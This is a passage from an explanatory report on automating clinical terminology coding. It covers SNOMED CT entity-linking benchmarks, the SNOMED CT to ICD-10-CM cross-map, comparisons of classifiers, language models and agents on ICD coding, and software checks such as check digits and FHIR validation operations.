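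Six annotators with clinical backgrounds labelled the 272 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. Entrants could train their systems on 204 of these, and the organisers kept the other 68 hidden for the test. The labels covered findings, procedures and body structures, with no combined concepts. They did not show whether a condition was present or absent, so a system could get a perfect score and still record diseases that the doctor had ruled out.

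The score measures how much the system's answer overlaps with the annotators'. For each concept, the organisers divide the number of characters that both the system and the annotators linked to it by the number that either linked to it. Suppose a concept appears only once in the test, as "CT head", which has seven characters including the space. If the system links only "CT", it scores 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 for that concept. If it links "CT head" to a different concept, it scores 0, and the mistake also lowers the other concept's score. The final score is the average over all concepts, so a concept that appears once counts as much as one that appears 100 times.

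Annotators who labelled the same notes had an average overlap of 0.85, even ignoring small differences in where a mention began or ended. The organisers regard this as the highest score that a system could reach. The three winners were far below it:

| Team | Method | Score | Score weighted by frequency | Concepts seen in training | Concepts not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary | 0.420 | 0.619 | 0.526 | 0.270 |
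| SNOBERT | Two BERT models | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.521 | 0.235 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Language model with search | 0.378 | 0.572 | 0.470 | 0.231 |

*SNOBERT* (Kulyabin, Sokolov and colleagues, 2024) used one BERT model to find the mentions and another to link them to concepts. BERT is an older kind of language model that labels text but does not write it. The third team, the Udine group, used the system described above. The median entry scored 0.257, and the organisers' starter system scored 0.179.

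The dictionary's lead over SNOBERT was not statistically significant. The dictionary probably kept up with the other methods mainly because there were few examples to learn from. By Noori's count, 52% of the concepts in the training notes appear in only one note. A system that learns from examples can't learn much from a single case, whereas a dictionary can take a concept's names directly from SNOMED CT. The dictionary did best on concepts that were absent from the training notes, which fits this explanation. According to Gibboni, the KIRI team had planned to use a language model and built the dictionary only as a baseline, but switched to the dictionary when it looked more promising with the data available.

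The result does not show that a dictionary would beat a good search combined with one of today's models, which are much stronger than Mistral 7B. KIRI's system did outscore three newer models in the test by Born and colleagues, but only after training on that test's labels.

All three winners tended to fail on the same concepts, and a vote among them raised the score only to 0.442. "Symptom not changed" appeared 20 times in the data, 15 of them as the single word "stable", and no winner ever got it right. The annotators had much more often linked such wordings to "Patient's condition stable", so the systems output that concept instead. The two concepts are so close in meaning that the annotators may have chosen between them inconsistently.

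On the hardest concepts, the systems missed 43% of the characters entirely and linked 42% to the wrong concept. Nearly all the concepts in the missed text had five or fewer training examples. The organisers judged none of the three systems ready to support clinical decisions, although all three scored above 0.95 on the same quarter of the concepts.

### The continuing benchmark

In March 2026 SNOMED International opened a permanent version of the test, which its announcement, *SNOMED CT Entity Linking AI Benchmark*, calls the first continuous benchmark of its kind for SNOMED CT. Hardman and colleagues report that the new hidden test set has 5,000 labels from 20 notes. They also corrected about 4.5% of the older labels and released all 272 original notes for training. Scores on the new test are therefore not directly comparable with KIRI's 0.420. With only 20 notes in the test set, a narrow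 lead may be due to chance.

DrivenData, the company that hosts the benchmark, runs each entrant's code on the hidden notes and accepts commercial systems whose code is secret. Its leaderboard can change whenever a team publishes an entry. Teams decide whether to make their results public, so weak systems may be missing. SNOMED International's overview of its AI work, updated in September 2026, describes the benchmark without naming a leader.

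### Why short terms score higher than full notes

The Udine system chose the right concept for 89.1% of mentions in a test that supplied the mentions, but it scored 0.378 in the challenge, where it had to find them itself. Its F1 for finding mentions was only 0.724. The system can't search for a concept for a mention it misses, and it assigns a concept to any phrase it marks, even if the annotators did not mark that phrase.

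The two figures also weight concepts differently. The 89.1% counts every mention equally, so common concepts dominate it, while the challenge score gives rare concepts the same weight as common ones. Weighting by frequency raises the system's challenge score from 0.378 to 0.572. The gap is therefore due partly to the scoring and partly to the difficulty of reading notes.

Short expressions have other advantages. Each of the 437 ICPC-2 expressions stood alone, and the researchers accepted several codes for the ambiguous ones. They regarded four codes as relevant to "chest pain", for example, because the pain could come from the heart, the muscles, the lungs or an unknown source. In a patient's note, the surrounding text may make only one of these codes correct. ICPC-2 also has only about 1,300 categories, compared with more than 200,000 concepts in the parts of SNOMED CT that the challenge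 used.

Even short, clean terms can be hard to map. *Jackalope Plus Adventures*, by Kaduk, Talapova and colleagues, compared an automated mapping program with three experts on 749 terms from ICD and other vocabularies. An answer could contain several concepts, and it counted as a match only if all of them were the same as in the reference standard. The program matched the reference for 13% of the terms, compared with 54% to 68% for the experts. For another 63%, the program's answer partly overlapped with the reference. The program was not tuned for the task and finished in 16 minutes, while the experts took between 7 and 16 hours.

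## Producing ICD codes for a hospital stay

A hospital that has found the right SNOMED CT concept for every mention still needs a short, ordered list of ICD codes for payment and statistics. Software can produce this list by looking up each concept in a cross-map, a published table that links SNOMED CT concepts to ICD codes, or by assigning the codes directly from the whole record. The cross-map always gives the same answer, but it handles each concept separately, and many of the rules for coding a stay concern how the diagnoses relate to each other.

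### How the cross-map works

The US National Library of Medicine publishes a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM with each US edition. For countries that use WHO's version of ICD-10, SNOMED International has included a separate map in the international edition since January 2013.

SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) explains the American map. Each row links one SNOMED CT concept to at most one ICD code and has a rule for when the row applies. A concept's rows are divided into one or more groups. Each group produces at most one code, so a concept that needs two ICD codes has two groups. Within a group, software tests the rows in order and stops at the first one whose rule is true.

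One example is "Failure to gain weight" (36440009), which the National Library of Medicine (2013) also uses in its guide for software developers. The right code depends on the patient's age when the problem began:

| Order | Age at onset | ICD-10-CM code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 29 days | P92.6 Failure to thrive in newborn |
| 2 | Under 18 years | R62.51 Failure to thrive (child) |
| 3 | 18 years or over | R62.7 Adult failure to thrive |

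For a baby who stopped gaining weight at five months, the first rule is false and the second is true, so the software assigns R62.51 without checking the third. A ten-day-old baby satisfies both of the first two rules and gets P92.6 only because the P92.6 rule comes first. The software also needs a record of when the problem began, in addition to the date of birth.

Other rules depend on the patient's sex or on whether the record also contains a narrower concept. "Intentional salicylate poisoning" normally maps to a general code for deliberate poisoning with salicylates, but if the record also contains "Intentional aspirin poisoning", the map gives the code for aspirin. The map has a full set of these checks only for concepts with ten or fewer narrower concepts. For concepts with more than ten, it gives one default code and a warning that a narrower concept might need a different one.

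"Hypertensive heart failure" (46113002) has two groups. The first gives I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with failure. The second gives I50.9, heart failure of unspecified type, because a note under I11.0 asks for an additional code for the type of failure. When one concept produces several codes, the map lists them in the order the coding rules require, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Are all SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM codes included in the Map?*. The map does not order codes from different concepts, so it cannot be used to choose the main diagnosis for a stay.

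### When the map needs more information

The last row in a group often applies when no other rule is true or when the record lacks the necessary information. This row may or may not have a default code. For "Unexplained infertility", the map gives N97.9 for women and N46.9 for men. If the record does not state the patient's sex, the software gets no code, only a message that the code depends on the patient's sex, and it has to ask the user. The National Library of Medicine's *I-MAGIC*, a public demonstration of the map, is designed to do this.

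Some mapped codes are incomplete. "Fracture of shaft of ulna", a break in a forearm bone, maps to S52.209?, where the question mark stands for a missing seventh character that shows whether the code is for the first treatment, a later visit or a lasting effect. SNOMED CT concepts rarely include this information or specify left or right, so the map often gives a code for an unspecified side, with a note advising the user to check.

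Other concepts have no ICD code. In the September 2024 map, 10,277 of the 134,654 concepts (7.6%) had none (SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Release Notes* (2024)). They include normal findings, ambiguous concepts, and suspected conditions. Suspected conditions cause a problem for American hospitals, whose coders must record a "probable" infarction at discharge as if it were established. A program that stores it as a suspected infarction and relies on the map will get no code.

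SNOMED International states that the map is not meant for fully automatic coding and does not guarantee that an insurer will pay for the codes. The National Library of Medicine recommends that a clinician or coder review them.

### What the map loses and what it adds

"Abnormal perimenopausal bleeding" maps to N95.8, "Other specified menopausal and perimenopausal disorders". The ICD code does not mention bleeding, and the map's editors choose not to add a second code for such details. Similarly, "Eosinophilic peritonitis", an inflammation of the abdominal lining involving a particular type of white blood cell, maps to K65.8, "Other peritonitis".

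The map can also add information that the clinician never gave. "Poisoning by salicylate" does not specify whether the poisoning was deliberate, but American coding guidance treats it as accidental unless the record indicates otherwise, and the map follows that guidance. Diabetes of unstated type becomes type 2 for the same reason. These defaults are reasonable for filling in a claim, but a researcher who counts accidental poisonings will include some patients whose doctors did not record the intent.

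This is why nobody can simply reverse the map. K65.8 covers several kinds of peritonitis, so the code alone does not show which SNOMED CT concept the patient had. R62.51 could map back to "Failure to gain weight", but that would lose the age. The code for accidental salicylate poisoning can be used both when the poisoning is recorded as an accident and when no intent is recorded. Park and colleagues reversed the map only to propose candidates, which they then compared with the diagnosis name.

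### Rules that apply to the whole stay

Mapping every concept in a discharge summary would usually produce too many codes, in no useful order. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) describes how American coders instead work through one diagnosis at a time. They look it up in an alphabetical index, check the proposed code and its notes in a full list of codes, and then apply the official guidelines. In the 2019 edition, the index had 1,304 pages, the list 1,942 and the guidelines 120.

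Suppose a patient with metastatic cancer comes in for chemotherapy, reacts to a drug during the infusion, and also has high blood pressure and depression. The American and Swedish rules both put the chemotherapy code first. The drug reaction may need a separate code, and high blood pressure and depression are also coded if staff managed them during the stay.

Notes in the ICD also affect which codes a coder should use and in what order. For example, D63.1, anaemia in chronic kidney disease, has a note to code the kidney disease first (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *KREL*). Exclusion notes send a condition to a different code, so an old infarction is coded as I25.2 and not I21. Combination codes cover two or more conditions at once, and a coder may have to use one in place of the separate codes. I13, for instance, covers heart and kidney disease due to high blood pressure.

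In one of Soni and colleagues' cases, a man with metastatic prostate cancer came to hospital with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation caused by opioids. The hospital's coders gave his stay 17 codes, including codes for the constipation, the harmful effect of the opioid, the cancer, its spread to bone, pneumonitis, dementia, epilepsy, diabetes, long-term insulin use and an earlier brain haemorrhage. For the constipation, they chose K59.00 (unspecified constipation), although ICD-10-CM has a code for drug-induced constipation (K59.03). Hospital codes are a flawed reference standard, but most of the studies below rely on them.

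### Trained and untrained models on the same records

Before large language models, most automated ICD coding used classifiers, which are programs trained on thousands of coded records to score every code on a fixed list. A classifier returns the codes that score above a chosen limit. PLM-ICD, from 2022, is still one of the strongest. It can return only codes that appeared in its training data, so it cannot invent a code but will miss any real code that was absent from that data.

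*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared PLM-ICD with two small language models at assigning diagnosis and procedure codes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. The table shows F1 as a percentage for PLM-ICD and for Qwen3-4B, the larger language model. The last column averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one.

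| Method | 50 most common codes | All codes | Average per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD classifier | 73.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, best result from instructions alone | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on coded notes | 73.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| The same, plus hints about missed codes | 73.4 | 58.7 | 21.2 |

Training on coded notes made by far the biggest difference. It taught the model the answer format and which codes the hospital tends to use. The untrained model often failed at both.

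In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several lists of codes for the same note, and a program calculates each list's F1. Training then makes the better lists more likely, using this score:

advantage = (F1 of the list − average F1 of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four lists have F1 scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training moves the model away from the first list and towards the last. Wang and colleagues gave the model hints during training about which correct codes it had missed earlier. The hints added only 0.1 points to its F1 for "all codes", which excludes the rarest codes, those with fewer than ten examples in the training data.

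The untrained model that scored 3.0% is far smaller than the best language models, so its score is a poor guide to how well they perform. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 8,066 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries without training it on them. Its best F1 with a published coding method was 42.8%. Three classifiers older than PLM-ICD, trained on other MIMIC-IV records, scored between 52.5% and 58.1%.

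The order reversed on 120 notes from ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated consultations, where Claude scored 44.9% and the best of the three classifiers scored 32.2%. The classifiers had learned from one hospital's discharge summaries and codes, which helped them only on similar records. A hospital with many years of coded stays therefore has good reason to train a model on them. A clinic without such data is probably better off using a large language model with a good search.

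*Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) tested 11 models, without training them for the task, on only ten frequent groups of codes. None had an F1 above 57%. The models did worse on the main diagnosis than on the full set of diagnoses. However, they received only a list of medical terms that another program had extracted from each summary, which may have made it harder to tell why the patient had come in. Google, OpenAI and others have since replaced these models.

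### Rare codes, injuries and agents

Eng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, compared three kinds of system on MIMIC-IV. The first was PLM-ICD, and the second was CodeSeeker, in which a language model analyses the note, locates possible codes, assigns codes and verifies them, always in that order. The third was an agent that could search the index, the list of codes and the guidelines in any order. It could submit only codes that had appeared in its searches, so it could not invent any.

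The researchers called a code rare if it occurred up to 100 times in the classifier's training data, uncommon if it occurred 101 to 1,000 times, and common if it occurred more often. They used 150 notes to test codes of all kinds and 153 notes to test codes for injuries and their causes. CodeSeeker and the agent both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 to produce the F1 scores in this table.

| Codes tested | PLM-ICD | CodeSeeker | Agent |
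|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, rare | 0.227 | 0.560 | 0.354 |
| All kinds, uncommon | 0.471 | 0.483 | 0.425 |
| All kinds, common | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.577 |
| Injuries and causes, rare | 0.256 | 0.010 | 0.276 |
| Injuries and causes, uncommon | 0.375 | 0.027 | 0.363 |
| Injuries and causes, common | 0.435 | 0.013 | 0.280 |

CodeSeeker did much better than the classifier on rare codes, probably because it could look them up and did not need many examples. Its score on these codes also depended on the language model, falling to 0.341 with GPT-5.2.

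CodeSeeker failed almost completely on injuries. If a patient breaks a wrist in a fall at home, the coder may need one code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place, with a seventh character on some of them. CodeSeeker's fixed search did not retrieve the codes for cause and place. The agent found more of them, but the classifier, which doesn't look anything up, did about as well on the rarer injury codes and clearly better on the common ones, presumably because it had learned which codes tend to occur together.

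Most of the injury codes the agent missed, between 66% and 86% depending on the type of code, had not appeared in any of its searches. Notes seldom prompt a search for the place of an accident, so an agent has to know from the guidelines that it should look. A wrong seventh character explained at most 3% of the missed codes.

Choosing between codes was also difficult on notes of all kinds. Eng and colleagues tested six language models as agents, and each model's searches returned between 63,000 and 178,000 codes in total. The agents submitted fewer than 4% of these, and only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes were right. Still, searching was better than relying on memory. Without tools, Claude's F1 fell from 0.354 to 0.182 on rare codes and from 0.280 to 0.050 on common injury codes.

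Letting the agent consult the classifier helped GPT-5.2 but made Claude worse on rare codes, because Claude then put more effort into checking the classifier's suggestions and less into its own searches. Neither model improved on injury codes. With so few notes, small differences between the systems may be due to chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

### Following the manual from start to finish

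Soni and colleagues tested GPT-5 more strictly. They gave it 1,000 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and the 2019 coding manual, and excluded stays with codes that had changed between yearly editions. A stay had 12.85 codes on average, and an answer counted as an exact match only if it contained every code in the hospital's list and no others.

GPT-5 used the manual in four ways, and none gave an exact match for more than 1% of stays:

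| Method | Precision | Recall | Main diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 52% | 33% | 42.7% |
| Repeated searches | 59% | 37% | 45.7% |
| One agent with tools for browsing the manual | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% |
| A sequence of specialised agents | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% |

An exact match is a strict requirement. Even a coder with a 95% chance of getting each of 13 codes right, independently of the others, would get the whole list right only about half the time. Coders also disagree with each other, but that cannot explain why GPT-5 missed more than 60% of the codes with every method.

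The instructions may partly explain the low recall. The prompts for the two search methods told GPT-5 to leave out a code if it was unsure, which helps avoid false diagnoses but lowers recall. However, the agent with browsing tools had instructions to check for missing secondary diagnoses before it answered, and its recall was even lower.

Soni and colleagues also read 25 of that agent's failed attempts at ICD coding. In 22, the first visible error was a global inconsistency, which usually meant the agent chose the wrong index term or family of codes early and then followed the rules correctly. In the other three, it stopped before checking all the secondary diagnoses. A program that checks only whether each code is valid would miss both kinds of error. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, and the researchers did not test a model trained for ICD coding.

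### Adding the rules to the search

KREL, the system by Chen and colleagues, gives the language model the relevant coding rules along with the candidate codes. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the note, extracts each condition with the supporting text, and rewrites it for the search. "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b".
2. An embedding search moves down the ICD hierarchy from broad categories to specific codes. It keeps many branches open, so that it doesn't discard the right code too early.
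3. A second model ranks the candidates, and the program keeps at most 50 per note. It adds any rules that link them, such as "code first" notes and combination codes.
4. GPT-4o compares the candidates and rules with the full note and chooses the final codes.

Chen and colleagues tested KREL on MDACE, a set of manually coded hospital notes, and let it choose from all of ICD-10-CM. Its F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for the best of the other language model methods. On 500 MIMIC-IV summaries, the gain was smaller, from 0.33 to 0.39.

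These two tests did not include a classifier. In another test on MDACE, limited to the codes that occur in the data set, KREL scored 0.49 and the classifier PLM-ICD scored 0.48. KREL's advantage over the classifier is therefore that it can use the whole ICD, and it may not be more accurate on familiar codes.

KREL's results on MDACE also show where codes get lost:

| Stage | Codes per note | Precision | Recall |
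|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 467 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| After ranking | 49 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| After the final choice | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The final answers missed 47% of the correct codes, and the search had already missed more than half of those. Improving the search would probably help more than replacing GPT-4o in the last step with a newer OpenAI model.

Removing the coding rules lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, but just 30 of the 541 correct codes depended on one of those rules. KREL found 20 of these 30. Asking GPT-4o several times and combining the answers found six, and Code Like Humans, the workflow that Eng and colleagues call CodeSeeker, found three. The rules help with the codes they cover, but KREL includes only rules that link specific codes, not the written guidelines on choosing the main diagnosis or on which conditions to code.

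### Asking the clinician for missing detail

A coding system can't recover details missing from a patient's notes. American hospitals employ specialists who send doctors questions about these gaps, and Cohen and colleagues at Amazon tested whether a language model could ask the questions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts the codes, asks one short question, updates the codes with the answer, and repeats this up to five times. It can stop early if it has no useful question to ask.

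The main test used transcripts of 3,000 real primary care visits. F1 rose from 31.4% with no questions to 38.7% with up to one, 43.0% with up to three and 44.3% with up to five. On MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, a closer match to coding a hospital stay, F1 rose less, from 41.9% to 47.6%.

These gains are an upper limit, because no doctor took part. Claude also played the clinician, with access to the descriptions of the correct codes, and gave answers of up to five words. A real doctor might not remember, answer wrongly or ignore the question. The researchers did not measure how long the questions would take.

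In a separate check of draft notes from the same visits, a clinician could supply about 47% of the missing facts in a brief answer. Many of these were examination findings that the doctor saw but never said aloud. Another 33% were in the patient's existing record, so software with access to it should look there before asking the clinician.

Simple questions were enough to complete a note, but harder ones about the side of the body, the exact structure or whether a condition was acute kept improving the codes. About 9% of the coding questions made the codes worse. Often the model asked for information it already had, or changed its codes even though the answer contained nothing new. A developer could prevent some of this by leaving the codes unchanged unless the answer adds a fact.

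### CODEXA in South Australia

Most of these studies use data from the same Boston hospital, but *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) describes CODEXA, a system built for a working health service. CODEXA suggests codes to clinical coders in the Central Adelaide network, which treats about 40% of the state's public patients. It uses Longformer, an older type of language model designed for long documents, which the team trained on 500,000 coded hospital episodes. The system draws its codes from the Australian versions of the diagnosis and procedure classifications and calculates the funding they would bring.

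CODEXA had an F1 of 71% on 50,000 episodes that the models had not seen. These included many routine dialysis visits, which are nearly identical, and CODEXA scored over 99% in the dialysis units. On the other episodes, about 32,000 complex acute ones, F1 fell to 57.86%. The lower figure is the better guide to how much the system could help a coder, because the hospitals already code the dialysis visits automatically.

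On these complex episodes, CODEXA chose exactly the right main diagnosis 52% of the time and the right main procedure 53% of the time. Its precision was 64.72% and its recall 55.53%. These would normally give an F1 of about 60%, so the team may have averaged F1 scores calculated for each episode or code.

Malycha and colleagues consider the result broadly similar to the 58% to 61% that the best classifiers achieve on MIMIC data, but the codes, patients and records differ. The figures come from an internal report, and all but one of the authors own shares in the company that helped build the system. As of September 2026, coders were testing CODEXA but not yet using it in their normal work, so its effect on their accuracy or speed is unknown.

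F1 also varied between departments, from 79–87% in focused specialties such as neurology to 24–47% in psychiatry and for patients with several complex illnesses. A hospital could start with the departments where the suggestions are usually right, but the suggestions would help least with the stays that are hardest to code.

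## Checking a code before it is stored

Classifiers, cross-maps and language models can all produce wrong codes, but software can catch some of them before they enter a patient's record. The table lists the checks in a practical order, starting with the quickest. The last column names the operation that performs the check in FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses | FHIR operation |
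|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 787-2, a LOINC code, in a SNOMED CT field | An invented number of the right length | None needed |
| Check digit | 48694003, one digit away from the code for anxiety | About one random number in ten | None needed |
| Existence in the named edition | An invented number with a correct check digit | A retired code | `$validate-code` on the code system |
| Active status | A retired code | A current code for a body part | `$lookup` |
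| Permitted subset | "Chin structure" entered as a diagnosis | A code for the wrong disease | `$validate-code` on a value set |
| Official name against the text | The code for myocardial infarction beside "anxiety" | A false diagnosis in the text itself | `$validate-code` with a name, for part of the check |
| Age, sex and other data | A newborn's code in an adult's record | A wrong diagnosis that is plausible for the patient | None |

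A model that can choose only from numbered candidates cannot invent a code. The checks are still worth running, because the record system may hold a different edition and staff sometimes type codes by hand.

### Format and the check digit

A SNOMED CT identifier has 6 to 18 digits, and SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* explains the fixed role of the last three. In 48694002, the code for anxiety, the final 2 is the check digit. The "00" before it marks the number as the identifier of a concept from the international edition, whereas "01" would mark it as the identifier of one of a concept's names, which have their own identifiers.

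SNOMED CT identifiers for concepts from extensions have "10" just before the last digit, and the seven digits before the "10" identify the organisation that issued the number. In 16837681000119104 (type 2 myocardial infarction), those seven digits are 1000119, which Born and colleagues trace to Kaiser Permanente. These digits do not show which editions now include the concept.

The check digit uses a method that the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* sets it out as lookup tables, but the same calculation is possible by hand:

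1. Start with a running value of 0 and take the digits from right to left.
2. Replace each digit by moving it along the cycle 0→1→5→8→9→4→2→7→0. The last digit of the identifier does not move, the one to its left moves one step, the next moves two, and so on. The digits 3 and 6 are outside the cycle and swap with each other at every step.
3. Combine the replacement, d, with the running value, r, using the rules below. "Mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5, so 8 mod 5 is 3 and −1 mod 5 is 4.

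| Running value r | Replacement d | New running value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | (r + d) mod 5 |
| 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 5 + ((r + d) mod 5) |
| 5 to 9 | 0 to 4 | 5 + ((r − d) mod 5) |
| 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | (r − d) mod 5 |

For 48694002, this gives:

| Digit, from the right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Running value | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

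The final value is 0, so the identifier is valid. If someone types 48694003 instead, the running values are 3, 4, 9, 9, 9, 6, 5 and 1, so the check fails.

Verhoeff's method catches every error that gets one digit wrong or swaps two neighbouring digits. Adding up the digits would miss the swaps, because 4 + 9 equals 9 + 4. Verhoeff's method misses about 10% of the errors in which someone adds or drops a digit. SNOMED International expects it to miss 2% to 3% of human errors overall, given the mix found in a study of 12,000 errors.

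Random numbers pass the check more often: each has a one in ten chance. Whatever the other digits are, each of the ten possible last digits gives a different final value, and only a final value of 0 passes.

In Born and colleagues' tests, the codes that language models invented passed less often than that, since nearly all were malformed. This may be because many of them differ from a real identifier by a single digit, an error the check always catches. In one setting, 27% of GPT-5.2's malformed codes also had an invalid pair of digits before the check digit, so software should test that pair too.

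ICD-10 codes have no check digit. Software can test their general format, but only a lookup in the right list shows whether a code exists.

### Looking the code up

`$validate-code` sends a code to a terminology server, which returns true or false, a message about any error, and a recommended name. The request should state the edition of SNOMED CT and its release date. HL7 warns that a date alone is not always safe, and that a server may use its latest international edition if the request doesn't name one. The server could then reject valid codes from a hospital that uses the US edition.

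The right edition is the one in force when staff treated the patient, which is not always the newest. `$validate-code` also accepts a date, so software can check whether a code was available then. For example, a September visit coded in October needs the previous ICD-10-CM edition, because a new one starts each October.

Retired concepts remain in the edition, so software also has to read the "inactive" property, which `$lookup` can return. Even with retrieval, about 0.6% of the distinct codes in Born and colleagues' study were retired, presumably because the search index included old concepts.

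SNOMED CT links many retired concepts to possible replacements, and `$translate` can follow the links. HL7 treats "same as" and "replaced by" as reliable matches, but "possibly equivalent to" and "alternative" as inexact. Software can reasonably make the reliable replacements automatically and send the inexact ones to a person.

The next check needs a value set, HL7's term for a defined list of codes. A hospital can list the codes one by one or give a rule, such as everything beneath "clinical finding". In one of HL7's examples, the software checks whether 22298006 belongs to a value set of organisms. The server returns a negative result, along with the code's meaning, "Myocardial infarction".

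The `$expand` operation returns all the codes in a value set, for example to fill a menu. The `$subsumes` operation compares two concepts and can show that "Disorder of liver" is broader than "Viral hepatitis". If one mention has produced both codes, the software can drop the broader one.

Only billable codes are permitted on American claims. The 2025 ICD-10-CM table that Park and colleagues used had 97,584 entries, of which 74,260 were billable. The rest, nearly a quarter, were real codes that an insurer would reject as incomplete.

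### Comparing the code with the text

If a model writes a name beside its code, software can compare that name with the official ones. HL7 accepts any term that SNOMED CT lists for the concept, so "Heart attack" is correct for 22298006 and "Anxiety" is not. By default, a wrong name makes `$validate-code` return false. A lenient setting accepts the code despite the wrong name, so it is unsuitable for checking a model's output.

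The comparison is useful because a model can name the right disease and still write the wrong code. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct description with the wrong ICD-10-CM code. If the description is an official title, software can look up its code.

Park and colleagues' pipeline compared names only when the model's code was not billable. In those cases, it found a code by name or similar spelling for 4.5% of all the diagnoses it extracted, kept a flagged, unconfirmed code for 7.3% and left 5.0% uncoded. Comparing names first would have tested the billable codes as well.

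A code and its name can match even when the note supports neither. A model may write I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, for a patient who should have I11.9, the same disease without heart failure. Both codes are real and billable, and the model may have copied the official name exactly, so a person or program has to read the note to find the error.

Yuan and colleagues found many such near misses in a test on 120 outpatient notes. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 43.0% for exact codes and 53.8% when matches up to two levels higher in the hierarchy also counted. Anthropic has since released many newer models.

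One remedy is to collect the codes near the model's answer in the hierarchy and the index, typically a few dozen, then give a model the note and have it choose again. This step reportedly raised F1 by up to 16 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The same model gained about as much from training on 67 coded notes. Collecting more codes makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also adds more codes that are almost right.

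Chen and colleagues have a model rate each code as supported by the note, possible, or not supported, and their system keeps the supported and possible ones. A hospital could store only the supported codes and have a person review the possible ones. It should not rely too much on the ratings, since a model that misread a sentence when choosing the code may misread it again.

### Conflicts with the rest of the record

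FHIR's terminology operations do not take the patient's age or sex into account, so the record system needs its own rules for checking a code against the patient's record. P92.6, failure to thrive in a newborn, should raise a warning in an adult's record. I21.9, unspecified acute myocardial infarction, should also raise a warning if the infarction happened more than 28 days before admission.

A conflict between a code and the patient's recorded age or sex does not show which entry is wrong. The date of birth may be incorrect, or a mother's diagnosis may have been entered in her baby's notes. Rules about sex need particular care because the recorded sex may not match the patient's organs, as with some transgender patients. Asking a person to review the conflict is safer than rejecting the code automatically.

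When a diagnosis has both a SNOMED CT and an ICD code, the two can also conflict. Software can send them to `$validate-code` together. HL7 allows servers to check whether the codes are consistent but does not require it.

*Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes an ICD-10 system that checks whether a code is on the list, whether the text supports it, whether the text negates it, whether the dates fit, and whether the code excludes another code. Only the first check is guaranteed to work, and the rest are rules of thumb.

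The system also learns new pairs of phrases and codes from clinical text and keeps those that pass the checks. In an audit of 200 pairs that had passed, 82% were right. This is weak evidence about how well such checks work in general, because Yu is the sole author, works for a health software company, and gives the system's precision as 92% in one place and 88% in another.

### When to withhold a code

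A person should review some cases regardless of the model's confidence score, including codes that fail a check and mentions that fit two concepts equally well. It also makes sense to hold back a new diagnosis that would put the patient on a disease register if nothing else in the record supports it. In all these cases, the software should keep the original words and leave the code empty, although the patient will be left out of registers and reminders until someone deals with the case.

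For other cases, developers can use the model's confidence, but models that state their confidence in words or percentages usually overstate it, according to research reviewed in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026). Calibration means adjusting the figure to match how often the model is right. If a model reports 95% confidence in each of 400 codes and experts find that 320 are correct, the hospital should treat "95%" from this model as 80%.

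The hospital also has to decide how much confidence a code needs before it is stored. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to choose this threshold that works with any confidence score, because it directly measures the errors at different thresholds on a set of answers that people have checked. It also allows for the chance that those answers were easier than usual.

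Suppose the hospital will tolerate errors in 5% of the codes it stores automatically:

| Threshold | Codes accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | about 4.8% |
| Loose | 600 | 27 | 4.5% | about 6.2% |

Both error rates are below 5%, but only the strict threshold keeps the upper limit below 5%, so the hospital should use that one. The result holds only for notes like those in the test set, so a new department or style of letter may need a new test.

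Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every code a score of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the score which codes to withhold. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) found that calibrated scores from models that work on computer programs also did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

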